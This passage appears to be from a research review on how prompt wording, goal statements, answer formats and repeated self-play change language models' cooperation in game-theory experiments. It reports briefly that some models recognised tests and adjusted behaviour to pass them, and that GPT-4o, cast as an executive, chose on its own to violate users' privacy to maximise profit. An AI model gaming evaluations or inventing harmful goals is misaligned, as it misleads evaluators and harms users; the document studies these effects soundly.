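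GPT-4o did respond to payoffs in another game, the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. It accepted every uneven offer that gave it 40 points, but only 54% of those that gave it 15, even though rejecting left it with 10. These rejections look like a concern for fairness, and they conflict with the instruction to maximise points.

Lu and colleagues describe o3-mini and o4-mini as sensitive to incentives. In the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, this is an interpretation rather than a measurement, because both models defected almost always under all six sets of payoffs. Defecting in reply earns more in every set, so a payoff-sensitive agent would always defect, but so would an agent that followed the goal stated in the prompt, recalled the textbook answer or was simply selfish. The Ultimatum Game provides better evidence. Both models accepted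 every offer, which earns more than rejecting it, so they were not just choosing the uncooperative answer in every game. However, accepting is also the textbook answer for a self-interested responder, so the models may have recalled it.

Sensitivity to payoffs doesn't have to be selfish. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of GPT-4o on 400 examples of choices that balance self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This "moral" version returned cooperation 32% of the time when T was 90 and R was 45, but always did so in the other five payoff sets, where mutual cooperation was worth more. Another version, trained on self-interested choices, never returned cooperation. Neither version played like the original GPT-4o with a stronger goal sentence in its prompt, so for this model, at least, the training affected play much more than the instruction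 did.

### When the numbers appear

The way payoffs are displayed could affect an agent even if the goal stays the same. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 single-round scenarios about risks from AI, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and 379 games of Chicken. In one, a defence minister and a rival country must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. The story describes accelerating alone as "my best outcome" and limiting alone as "by far my worst case", so a reader can rank the outcomes without seeing numbers.

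OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios, and another call to the same model rejected those with a weak story or the wrong game structure. Nearly all the remaining scenarios had payoffs in the correct order. Two people read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs and agreed on the type of game in 26. The dilemmas are therefore clearer than in many story-based tests, although recognising the game is easier than deciding how much each outcome should matter.

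Fifteen models played against copies of themselves. In the stories structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 47% of the time on average, but Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

For 14 of the models, Cobben and colleagues compared the plain stories with versions that also printed the payoffs. They measured how often choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fit a Nash equilibrium, and how often they fit the outcome with the highest total payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by switching moves alone; in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is mutual defection. Printing the payoffs raised the share of equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that maximize the total payoff by 10.6.

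The average again combines quite different responses. The second score fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It rose in Grok 4.1 Fast and hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, so an evaluator who tested only GPT-4o would have missed the drop.

Strategic reasoning doesn't readily explain the change in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, an agent seeking its own best outcome needs only the ranking of outcomes, which the stories already give, so adding numbers should not change its choice. Recall is a better explanation, since a payoff table makes the game easier to recognise, although recognising the game did not make the models' choices steadier in Robinson and Burden's stories. Sycophancy to payoffs would also produce the change if the models treat numbers as a hint that they should maximise something.

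A more charitable explanation is that the agent cares somewhat about the other player and needs to know how large the payoffs are, because the threshold for w depends on them. It might cooperate when "my best outcome" sounds only slightly better than mutual restraint, then defect when it learns that the difference is large. Researchers could check this by choosing numbers so that an agent gives up little by cooperating in half the scenarios and a lot in the other half. If adding the numbers raised defection equally in both halves, the size of the payoffs would not be the reason.

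Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories and left only the payoffs. In the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, models chose the equilibrium move 91.2% of the time on average. This is a much larger change than adding numbers to a story, but it is weaker evidence about sycophancy. In the weapons story, acceleration risks accidental escalation, which could harm people outside the game. A bare payoff table involves no such people, so a decent agent has fewer reasons to cooperate. Adding numbers to an otherwise unchanged story is the better test, because the possible victims remain.

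Cobben and colleagues used another model to check whether the written reasoning of ten models showed them recognising a test and changing their behaviour to pass it. It did in 0.34% of cases overall, and in no more than 2% for any model. This suggests that explicit test-taking was rare, but the check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. A model could also choose the answer that a prompt seems to invite without thinking about tests.

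### Defection without a stated goal

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to removing the goal sentence. Its framework, MoralSim, does not give agents explicit goals. Nine models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a two-player public goods game, with a memory of the previous three rounds. Each model faced an opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected. In some runs, the game ended early if the agent's payoff fell below a threshold.

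Each game had a neutral version and three versions with a moral context. In one, the players had signed a contract to report their earnings honestly; in another, they competed in a market where they could violate users' privacy; and in the third, they chose between cheap and environmentally safe production. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices, counting contributions to the public good in proportion to their size.

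| Model | Trained to reason at length | Neutral version | Moral contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning mode off | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning mode off | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.7% | 15.3% |
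| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Qwen3 never cooperated in the neutral version. The prompt didn't tell it to maximise its own payoff, so it wasn't following such an instruction. It also defected from the first round, so it didn't learn to defect by watching its opponents. It may have been selfish, recalled a standard answer or assumed that it should try to win any game with payoffs. Constant defection was the best reply to both opponents and earned Qwen3 the highest payoff available.

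An agent can infer a goal from its role. In the privacy version, the agent is the chief executive of a company that earns one unit of profit per user. If neither company violates privacy, they share the market equally, while a lone violator takes 75% of it. Backmann and colleagues quote reasoning in which GPT-4o decides to use privacy-violating data "to maximize potential profit", although nobody had told it to maximise profit. This is perhaps the best example in these studies of an agent following the payoffs, but a model imitating a ruthless executive would write much the same thing.

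All nine models cooperated more in the moral contexts than in the neutral version, so none of them responded only to the payoffs. But the contexts add reasons to cooperate beyond a general concern for others. For example, a signed contract to report earnings truthfully comes close to an instruction, so an agent might honour it out of obedience. Comparing how often agents break such a contract with how often they choose an equally harmful act that breaks no agreement would help to separate obedience from concern about harm.

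The three models trained to reason at length cooperated less on average than the other six (7% against 22% in the neutral version, and 23% against 50% in the moral contexts), but reasoning may not be the cause. o3-mini and GPT-4o had the same rate in the neutral version, and the two DeepSeek models differed by only 5 points there and 7 in the moral contexts. The two groups also differ in developer and in much else besides reasoning. Running the same model with its reasoning mode on and off would be a fairer test, but Backmann and colleagues didn't do this for Claude and Gemini, to save money.

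GPT-4o cooperated more when the prompt told it to maximise its points than when it had no explicit goal, which is hard to reconcile with the goal sentence being the main influence on its play. It cooperated in about 20% of choices in MoralSim's neutral games, which gave it no explicit goal, but in nearly all first moves in the game of Lu and colleagues, which told it to maximise its points. o3-mini cooperated less with a goal, falling from 20% without one to about 1% with one. The games and opponents differ too much to attribute either change to the goal sentence, and both models are now old.

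### Obedience in a delegate

People who delegate a task to an agent want it to follow the goal they state. A buyer who writes "get the lowest price you can" doesn't want the agent to concede a few hundred dollars out of politeness to the seller. By this standard, GPT-4o was a poor delegate in the sequential game. Each time it returned cooperation, it gave up between 5 and 45 points that it was told to earn, and a more explicit instruction did not stop it.

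This defence covers only goals that the user has stated. GPT-4o, playing a chief executive in MoralSim, received a role and a description of how profits arise, and supplied the goal itself. A company that deployed such an agent could violate users' privacy even though nobody had asked the agent to put profit ahead of privacy. Even a stated goal usually leaves something out, since few people who ask an agent to maximise profit want it to break contracts.

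Instruction-following makes it harder to measure a model's own disposition. If an agent defects when prompted to maximise its own points and cooperates when prompted to maximise the total, the experiment has mainly shown that it follows instructions. It might still be selfish or generous when its instructions are vague. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, but one could reasonably call those models selfish only if they also defected under a different stated goal.

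## How the requested answer format changes choices

A prompt for a repeated game usually ends with instructions on how to reply, which may call for one word, a few sentences of argument, or JSON with named fields. Changing the format leaves the payoffs and the goal the same, but it affects what the model has already written when it names its move, which could change the move. The format also affects how often the program fails to read the reply, which can distort the cooperation rate.

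### What the model writes before it chooses

A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It computes each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, and it can't change earlier tokens. In Ye and colleagues' harness, the JSON puts the action before a short reason, so the agent commits to a move before it has written any argument. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also put the choice first in their networked experiment. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) put the reasoning before the choice.

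Let x be the prompt and r the reasoning that the model writes. If the reasoning comes first, the probability of cooperating is

P(C) = Σ P(r | x) · P(C | x, r),

where the sum runs over everything the model might write as its reasoning. If the choice comes first, the model draws it from P(C | x), with no r in between. The two probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time when it must choose at once. When it reasons first, half of its arguments are about reciprocity and lead it to cooperate 90% of the time, while the other half are about the known last round and lead it to cooperate 10% of the time. Its cooperation rate is then 50%, with the same rules, payoffs and opponent.

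A model that gives its move before its reason still does a great deal of computation before it produces its first token. But the reason can't have influenced the move, and the model writes it with the move already in its context. Such reasons are therefore weak evidence of why an agent cooperated or defected. In Ye and colleagues' harness, they can't influence the next round either, because the history lists only moves and payoffs.

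Asking the model to give a reason after its choice could still affect the choice, because the model reads the request before it answers and may favour a move that is easy to justify.

When a model gives its reasoning before its move, the two usually agree. El Mir and colleagues found that the move contradicted the reasoning in only 29 of 12,600 replies. In one, a DeepSeek model called cooperation the safest choice and then defected. This agreement would occur if the reasoning determined the move, but also if the model leaned towards a move from the start and wrote reasoning to fit it.

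### From a polite request to a forced format

Researchers can get a structured reply in several ways, which differ in how tightly they constrain the model's output. Most of these methods use a provider's API, the interface through which a program calls a model.

| Mechanism | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JSON instruction | The prompt describes the fields, and the model tries to comply | Broken syntax, extra text or wrong fields |
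| JSON mode | An API setting makes the model produce valid JSON | Missing fields, or fields in the wrong order |
| Constrained decoding | The system allows only tokens that fit a given schema (a description of the fields and permitted values) | The reply is readable, but the schema may leave no room for reasoning |
| Forced tool call | The model must reply by calling a function, with its move as an argument | The model may send the move without any visible reasoning |

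Constrained decoding can change an agent's choice even when every reply is readable. Suppose a model would begin its reply with "Cooperate" 10% of the time, "Defect" 20% of the time, and an explanation 70% of the time. If the schema allows only the two moves, the system excludes explanations and rescales the other two probabilities, so the agent cooperates one third of the time. In the replies that would have begun with an explanation, it might have cooperated far more or far less often.

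The mechanism can also differ between models in the same experiment. El Mir and colleagues used JSON mode for the models they reached through OpenAI and DeepInfra, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because Anthropic's interface didn't support it. So a difference between Claude and the others could come partly from the format. The format can't explain their main result, though, that some models stopped cooperating for good after a betrayal while others carried on. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped and Qwen and Llama usually carried on, but all four used the same provider and JSON mode.

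### Losses on tasks with a correct answer

Most evidence on output formats comes from tasks other than games. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared JSON mode, JSON instructions and a two-step method in which the model answers in prose and then converts its answer to JSON. Their models are now old, but one result shows the effect of field order clearly. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, JSON mode did much worse than a plain JSON instruction, and every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer before the reason.

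Stricter formats sometimes matched or beat free text. GPT-4o-mini scored 86% on the letter task with an interface that enforced a full schema, 83% in free text and 76% in JSON mode. On classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it ruled out stray answers. A move in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also a pick from a short list, but a good pick may depend on several steps of reasoning about later rounds, so neither the letter task nor classification closely matches the game.

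Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested newer models and attributes the losses to competition between filling in a format and working out the answer. When a model must do both at once, it does worse if it has little capacity to spare. The main test used 100 hard mathematics problems and a long JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. As a control, Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, to rule out prompt length alone as the cause. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

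| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from the length of its JSON replies, 49% of which hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so its loss must have another cause.

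The models recovered most of the loss when they could reason freely before writing any JSON. In a separate set of runs, Haiku scored 54.3% when it reasoned inside the JSON, 82.0% when it reasoned first and 89.0% without JSON. GPT-4o-mini's scores, in the same order, were 37.4%, 56.7% and 59.6%.

Game harnesses rarely use such an elaborate schema. With a simpler one that had a single field for reasoning, all four of Fan's models did about as well as in free text. With a field for the answer alone, GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. Haiku and Sonnet did not fall, possibly because they wrote out their working before the JSON, which an instruction to use JSON doesn't prevent. GPT-4o-mini did worst with a forced tool call, scoring 10% compared with 60% in free text, because it typically sent the answer without any working. For a game that asks for a move and a short reason, the JSON syntax therefore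 probably matters less than whether the model can reason before it answers.

The evidence that answer format doesn't affect Sonnet is weaker than it appears in the table. In another set of runs, Sonnet scored 93% with the detailed JSON, but only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, not to the format. But Sonnet's scores in the other formats stayed stable, so whatever changed seems to have made the model sensitive to the detailed JSON in particular.

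Putting the reasoning before the answer may not fully prevent the loss in performance from structured formats either. Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, had models write a plan for each problem and then follow it, either in prose or in JSON with the reasoning before the answer. A large Llama 3.1 model solved 75.5% of mathematics problems with prose plans and 63.5% with JSON plans. On a test of social reasoning, in which the model must infer what story characters have in mind, the figures were 78.9% and 73.2%. Mistral Large showed similar gaps. Of these tasks, the social test is the most like a game, since a player also has to anticipate what someone else will do.

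Fan's tasks are mostly mathematical, and all the tasks above have a correct answer. A social dilemma usually doesn't, so one can't call a change in cooperation a loss of accuracy or predict its direction from these results. If an agent cooperates by default and needs several steps to work out backward induction, a format that cuts reasoning short would make it more cooperative. The same format would make an agent less cooperative if it defects by default and needs several steps to work out that Tit-for-Tat will retaliate.

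### Models that reason before they reply

Many recent models can reason at length before the visible reply begins. Such a model may have chosen its move before it writes any JSON, in which case the order of the fields should matter much less.

The closest evidence is a small test by Fan of Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition problems. With JSON answers, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points (seven problems) lower when extended thinking was off and 2.3 points (three problems) lower when it was on. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Fan did not vary the order of the fields, so the test supports the general idea only weakly.

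You can't tell from a model's name whether it reasoned before answering. Sakai and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5 with "minimal" reasoning effort. In a harness that requires the choice first, that setting could determine whether the agent reasons before it moves, so researchers should treat it as part of the answer format and record it.

### Asking for a prediction first

None of these studies tests whether JSON or field order changes how often an agent cooperates. Ong's experiment comes closest because it compared replies with and without a request to reason first. When the moves were called X and Y, reasoning first made GPT-4o open with the mutually beneficial move more often, while Mistral-Nemo did so less often. There were few runs, but they give no reason to expect reasoning to affect every model in the same way.

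In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues provide better evidence that asking a model for extra output can change how it plays. They had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. When the choices matched, the player who preferred that option got 10 points and the other got 7. GPT-4's partner was a script that alternated between the options, as people often do in this game.

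When GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, it chose its preferred option in every round and so matched its alternating partner only half the time. To find out whether it had missed the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, and it predicted correctly from round 5 onwards. When they asked it to predict before choosing, it began to alternate from round 5 and matched its partner in 80% of rounds.

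Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, the step led players to match choices more often and raised the participants' scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid 8 points each and mutual defection 5, it slightly increased mutual cooperation (regression coefficient 0.24, P = 0.01) but had no detectable effect on the participants' scores.

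Asking a model to predict its partner's move before choosing changes more than the answer format, because it also directs the model's attention to the partner. A useful control would ask for the same prediction after the choice. The prompt would still mention the partner's next move, but the model would write its prediction too late to affect its own move. If play changed as much as before, the effect would come from the question in the prompt rather than from writing the answer first.

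What the prompt tells a model to reason about could matter as much as where the reasoning goes. In El Mir and colleagues' four-player Stag Hunt, each agent broadcasts one word and then chooses to hunt the stag or a hare. Everyone gets 10 points if all four hunt the stag. Otherwise, hare hunters get 3 and stag hunters get 0. In one arrangement, agents saw only their two neighbours' words. All four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt disclosed this restriction, and in every round when it did not.

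El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because the agents knew there were messages they couldn't see. But the prompt that told agents about the hidden messages also told them what to include in their reasoning: "Consider what unseen players might have said. Is it safe to cooperate?" That question encourages caution and might account for some of the collapse. The prompt without the disclosure also left out the number of players. A version that kept the disclosure but omitted the question would show how much the question contributed.

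Letting agents exchange messages can also change the answer format. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models play ten-round games, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised cooperation from 58.6% to 82.1%. But agents in the message condition wrote a sentence to their partner before choosing, while the others replied with only a single letter, so some of the increase could come from writing about the game first, regardless of what the partner wrote.

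In a follow-up test, even irrelevant text affected how likely a model was to switch moves between rounds. The researchers took recorded games and changed the text just before the request for a move. For Qwen 2.5, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and an unrelated passage that began "The sky is blue" reduced it by 7.4 points. The unrelated passage slightly increased switching in Gemma 2, so the effect isn't general. The researchers supplied this passage, whereas a model writes its own reasoning, but in both cases the model reads more text before choosing.

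### A four-way test of format

An experiment on cooperation could separate the effects of JSON, field order and free reasoning with four versions of the answer request.

| Requested reply | What differs from the row above |
|---|---|
| One word, the move | |
| JSON with the choice, then the reason | Adds JSON and a reason that comes too late to affect the move |
| JSON with the reason, then the choice | Moves the reason ahead of the choice |
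| Free text, then JSON in a second call | Takes JSON out of the reasoning step |

The persona, rules, history and payoffs should be identical across answer formats. A first test should use scripted opponents. The token limit should be high enough for the model to finish reasoning and still state its move. In the free-text version, a second call to the model should copy the move from its first reply. This call should receive only that reply, because if it also included the payoffs, the model might choose a move again instead of copying it.

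Comparing the two JSON orders is the most informative, because those versions differ only in the order of the fields. A difference between the one-word version and the choice-first JSON would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the JSON format or from the instruction to give a reason after the move. A fifth version, with JSON that contains only the move, would separate these two explanations.

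Researchers should run every version with the model's private reasoning switched on and off. If field order matters only when reasoning is off, that would support the explanation that the model needs to write an argument before it chooses. If field order matters equally in both cases, the model is probably responding to the wording of the request.

The results should show each opponent separately. An agent that reasons first might learn to defect more against Always-Cooperate and cooperate more with Tit-for-Tat, leaving its average cooperation rate unchanged.

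### Labels and the order of options

The answer request also names the moves in some order, and some models favour the first option whatever it is. Akata and colleagues excluded several small models, including versions of Llama 2, from their main experiments because these models chose the first option more than 95% of the time.

A model that picks the first option in 95% of rounds would look extremely cooperative if the prompt always listed cooperation first and extremely selfish if it always listed defection first. In self-play, both agents would cooperate in about 90% of rounds with the first order but only 0.25% with the second. Averaging the two orders gives each agent a cooperation rate of 50%, which removes the bias but wrongly makes the agent look undecided. Reporting both rates is better. If c₁ is the cooperation rate with cooperation listed first and c₂ the rate with it listed second,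 the average is (c₁ + c₂)/2 and the effect of position is c₁ − c₂.

Akata and colleagues checked whether such effects explained GPT-4's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it did not resume cooperating with a partner that had defected once and then always cooperated. They randomised the order of the options, labelled them with different pairs of letters (F and J, X and Q, R and H) and expressed payoffs in points, dollars or coins. GPT-4's unforgiving play mostly persisted, with the rate of mutual cooperation at or below 10% in all but two of the combinations, both of which used coins.

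Lorè and colleagues did not make this check, as they acknowledge. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative move was always A, A always came before B, and the payoff lines never changed order. This leaves their most striking results open to question. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 mostly alternated between A and B, even in a game where A gave a higher payoff whatever the partner did. The researchers point out that a preference for one label can't explain the alternation, since it would make a model repeat that label.

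But a preference for A could help explain why, with messages, the models settled mainly on A in all four games. A was the mutually beneficial move in each game, so the results could reflect either a growing interest in cooperation or a growing preference for the first letter. The higher payoffs don't show which, because agents that both choose A earn more whatever their reason.

A full check would independently vary which letter stands for cooperation, which letter comes first in the answer request, and which outcome comes first in the payoff list. This makes eight versions of the prompt. Swapping only the letters, as Ong did in the neutral version of the game, isn't enough because the order of the outcomes could still affect the choice.

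### When the program cannot read a reply

Every harness needs a fallback rule for replies in which the program can't find a move. Three recent studies use quite different rules.

| Study | First response | If there is still no readable move |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Ask once more | Record Defect |
| El Mir and colleagues | Ask once more, with a reminder of the format | Leave the round out of all statistics |
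| Lorè and colleagues | Take the first A or B that stands alone in the reply | Record B (defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma), stop the game and leave it out of the main analysis |

Recording unreadable replies as defections lowers the measured cooperation rate. Suppose an agent cooperates in 80% of rounds and its replies are equally likely to be unreadable whichever move it intends. If a share f of replies remains unreadable after any retry, the recorded cooperation rate is 0.8 × (1 − f). That rate is 78.4% for a one-word format with 2% unreadable replies and 68% for a JSON format with 15%. The researcher would report that JSON lowers cooperation by 10.4 percentage points, though the agent makes the same choices in both formats. In a repeated game, a falsely recorded defection may also lead the other player to defect in response.

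Failure rates can differ between formats by more than this. Tam and colleagues found that parsing errors were not the main reason for most of the losses they measured, but 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies to one set of mathematics problems were unreadable. At that rate, an agent that cooperated in 80% of rounds would appear to cooperate in 32% if unreadable replies were counted as defections.

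Field order can affect the failure rate. If the reasoning comes first and the reply reaches its token limit before the choice, the program never receives a move. If the choice comes first, a tolerant parser can still recover it from the unfinished JSON. Cooperation could therefore falsely appear lower in the reason-first version because more of its replies were cut off before the choice.

Leaving out failed rounds solves the problem in the worked example, because the remaining rounds still show 80% cooperation. It doesn't work when failures depend on the agent's choice. For example, an agent might write longer justifications when it intends to defect, and so run out of tokens more often in those rounds. In every case in the table, the agent truly cooperates in 80% of rounds and 15% of its replies fail.

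| Which replies fail | Failures recorded as defection | Failures left out |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of both kinds | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| 5% of cooperative replies, 55% of defections | 76.0% | 89.4% |
| 18.75% of cooperative replies, no defections | 65.0% | 76.5% |

In the middle row, recording every failure as a defection is more accurate than excluding failures. Excluding them can also bias the result slightly when failures depend on the round. If an agent cooperates in 90% of early rounds and 70% of late ones, and only late replies fail, because the history has grown long, excluding the failures gives too much weight to the early rounds.

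Asking again after an unreadable reply reduces failures but doesn't necessarily remove the bias they cause. If the second reply is a fresh draw with the same failure rates, the readable replies have the same mix of cooperation and defection as they would without the retry. At a temperature of 0, repeating an identical prompt usually produces the same unreadable reply. Adding a reminder of the format, as El Mir and colleagues do, makes a readable reply more likely but means the agent answers a slightly different prompt.

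Leaving out every game that contains a failed reply is practical only if failures are very rare. A ten-round game between two agents contains 20 moves. If 2% of replies fail independently, about a third of games will contain at least one failure. If 15% fail, only 4% of games will have no failures.

Lorè and colleagues could use this rule because they had to exclude only 39 of 19,200 games, although the exclusions were uneven. For Granite, they excluded 12 games with messages and one without. When they repeated their analysis with the fallback moves and unfinished games included, none of their 96 comparisons gained or lost statistical significance, which is good evidence that the recorded failures did not affect their conclusions.

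Their rule could also misread a reply without recording a failure. If a model ignored the instruction to send one letter and wrote "A cautious player would choose B", the program would find the letter A first and record cooperation. To catch such errors, someone has to compare a sample of full replies with the recorded moves. El Mir and colleagues avoid the problem by never inferring a move from words in the reply.

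When some replies remain unreadable, a researcher can report the range of possible cooperation rates without guessing what the agent intended. Counting every unreadable reply as a defection gives the lowest possible rate, and counting every one as cooperation gives the highest. In the worked example, the range is 78.4% to 80.4% for the one-word format and 68% to 83% for JSON. The ranges overlap, so the results give no evidence that the format changed the agent's choices.

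## How repeated interaction enlarges or shrinks a prompt effect

A change of wording affects one choice at a time, but researchers measure cooperation over a whole game. When two agents play each other, each agent's move appears in the other's next prompt. A new wording may make an agent slightly more likely to defect in round 2. If it does defect, its partner may retaliate in round 3, and both defections then appear in both agents' histories. By round 10, much of the difference between two wordings may come from how the agents reacted to each other. Interaction can also remove a prompt effect, for example when both wordings lead to unbroken cooperation.

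### A worked example

Suppose an agent defects unprovoked with probability e in each round, and defects for the rest of the game once its opponent has defected. This strategy, Grim trigger with occasional slips, illustrates the feedback but isn't a model of any LLM.

An Always-Cooperate opponent never defects, so this agent cooperates with probability 1 − e in every round. If a new prompt raises e from 2% to 10%, the agent's cooperation rate falls from 98% to 90%.

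For self-play, let q = 1 − e. In round 1 the agent cooperates with probability q. In round 2 it cooperates only if it doesn't slip and its partner didn't slip in round 1, which has probability q². Cooperation in round 3 requires the absence of four slips: the agent's own in that round, the partner's in rounds 1 and 2, and the agent's own in round 1, which would have made the partner retaliate in round 2. Each further round adds two more, so the cooperation rate over ten rounds is

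(q + q² + q⁴ + q⁶ + … + q¹⁸) / 10.

This is about 84% when e is 2% and about 45% when e is 10%. The table also shows the agent's results against the other three scripts, calculated the same way.

| Opponent | Cooperation when e = 2% | Cooperation when e = 10% | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-Cooperate | 98.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 91.3% | 64.1% | 27.1 |
| Random | 19.6% | 18.0% | 1.6 |
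| Always-Defect | 9.8% | 9.0% | 0.8 |
| A copy of the agent | 83.7% | 45.2% | 38.5 |

Random and Always-Defect trigger the agent's permanent retaliation so early that its own unprovoked defections hardly matter. Against Tit-for-Tat, the prompt's effect on these defections does matter, because Tit-for-Tat answers one by defecting, which triggers the agent's retaliation. But Tit-for-Tat never defects first, whereas in self-play the new prompt makes both players more likely to do so.

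A researcher therefore can't replace self-play with a pair of random or scripted opponents. Scripted opponents don't receive the prompt, and Always-Cooperate, Always-Defect and Random don't respond to the agent's moves either, so adding more of them wouldn't produce the feedback.

### The measured gap between fixed opponents and self-play

Ye and colleagues compare the two settings with a simple measure. Let Δ be the change in the cooperation rate when one prompt replaces another. They calculate it separately for each of the four scripts, drop the signs and take the average:

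S_fixed = (|Δ_Tit-for-Tat| + |Δ_Random| + |Δ_Always-Cooperate| + |Δ_Always-Defect|) / 4.

The effect in self-play is S_self = |Δ_self|, and the gap between the two is

A = S_self − S_fixed.

The prompt effect is larger in self-play when A is positive (amplification) and smaller when A is negative (attenuation). In the worked example, S_fixed is 0.094 and S_self is 0.385, so A is +0.291.

Dropping the signs stops opposite effects from cancelling out. A wording that raises cooperation by 30 points against one script and lowers it by 30 against another has changed the agent's behaviour, even though the two changes average to zero. But dropping the signs also means that A can't show a reversal. If a wording lowered cooperation by 20 points against every script and raised it by 20 in self-play, A would be zero.

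The table gives the results for the strategic persona as prose, bullets and a table.

| Model | Prose and bullets: S_fixed | S_self | A | Prose and table: S_fixed | S_self | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | +0.481 | 0.589 | 0.012 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | +0.462 | 0.429 | 0.143 | −0.286 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | +0.287 | 0.074 | 0.360 | +0.286 |
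| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 | 0.055 | 0.077 | +0.022 |

The 95% intervals exclude zero for every value of A except the last. For the change from prose to bullets, the interval runs from 0.327 to 0.622 in GPT-5.2 and from −0.108 to −0.066 in DeepSeek.

Testing a model only against scripts can be misleading. Gemini's cooperation changed by an average of only 7 points against the four scripts, which a researcher might have dismissed, but by about 36 points in self-play. With GPT-5.2, the table had a larger effect than the bullets against scripts, but in self-play the bullets had a very large effect and the table had almost none.

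Self-play can enlarge one prompt effect and shrink another in the same model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, changing from prose to bullets had a larger effect in self-play than against scripts, but switching between any two of the canonical, moralized and risk versions of the rules had a smaller effect. For instance, the effect of replacing the moralized version with the risk version was 11.2 points against scripts and 2.5 in self-play.

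### Signs of feedback in the payoffs

The published payoffs give some indication of whether GPT-5.2's agents were reacting to each other. If c is the cooperation rate in self-play and m is the share of rounds in which only one agent defects, the average payoff per round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is

1 + 2c + m/2.

When the persona changed from prose to bullets, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell by 75.2 points and its average payoff by 1.48. These figures imply that m, the share of rounds in which exactly one agent defected, rose by only about 5 points. Agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose version, so m must have been small there and can't have been higher than about 9% with bullets.

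If two agents each cooperated in 23% of rounds, independently of each other, they would make different moves in about 35% of rounds. GPT-5.2's agents made different moves far less often, as one would expect if one agent's defection quickly led to the other's.

Matching moves don't prove retaliation, because the two agents are copies of the same model with nearly identical prompts, and at a temperature of 0.3 they may simply make the same choice. Comparing results round by round is more informative, since the first round contains no feedback. Ye and colleagues calculate A for each round and find that its change over the rounds differs between models.

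### How interaction can hide an effect

Attenuation occurs when two prompts lead to different responses in situations that self-play seldom produces. For example, a wording that turns a Tit-for-Tat player into an unconditional cooperator changes nothing in self-play, so S_self is zero. But it raises cooperation by 90 percentage points against Always-Defect and by 45 against Random, so S_fixed is about 0.34 and A is −0.34.

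Attenuation can also occur when both prompts lead to almost constant defection in self-play, leaving little cooperation for either to change.

GPT-5.2's A of −0.578 probably has another cause. According to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, the model's agents cooperated least when their persona was written as a table, against all four scripts. Against Always-Cooperate, they earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with prose. Cooperating with that script earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the agents defected in practically every round with the table, including the first, and in practically none with prose.

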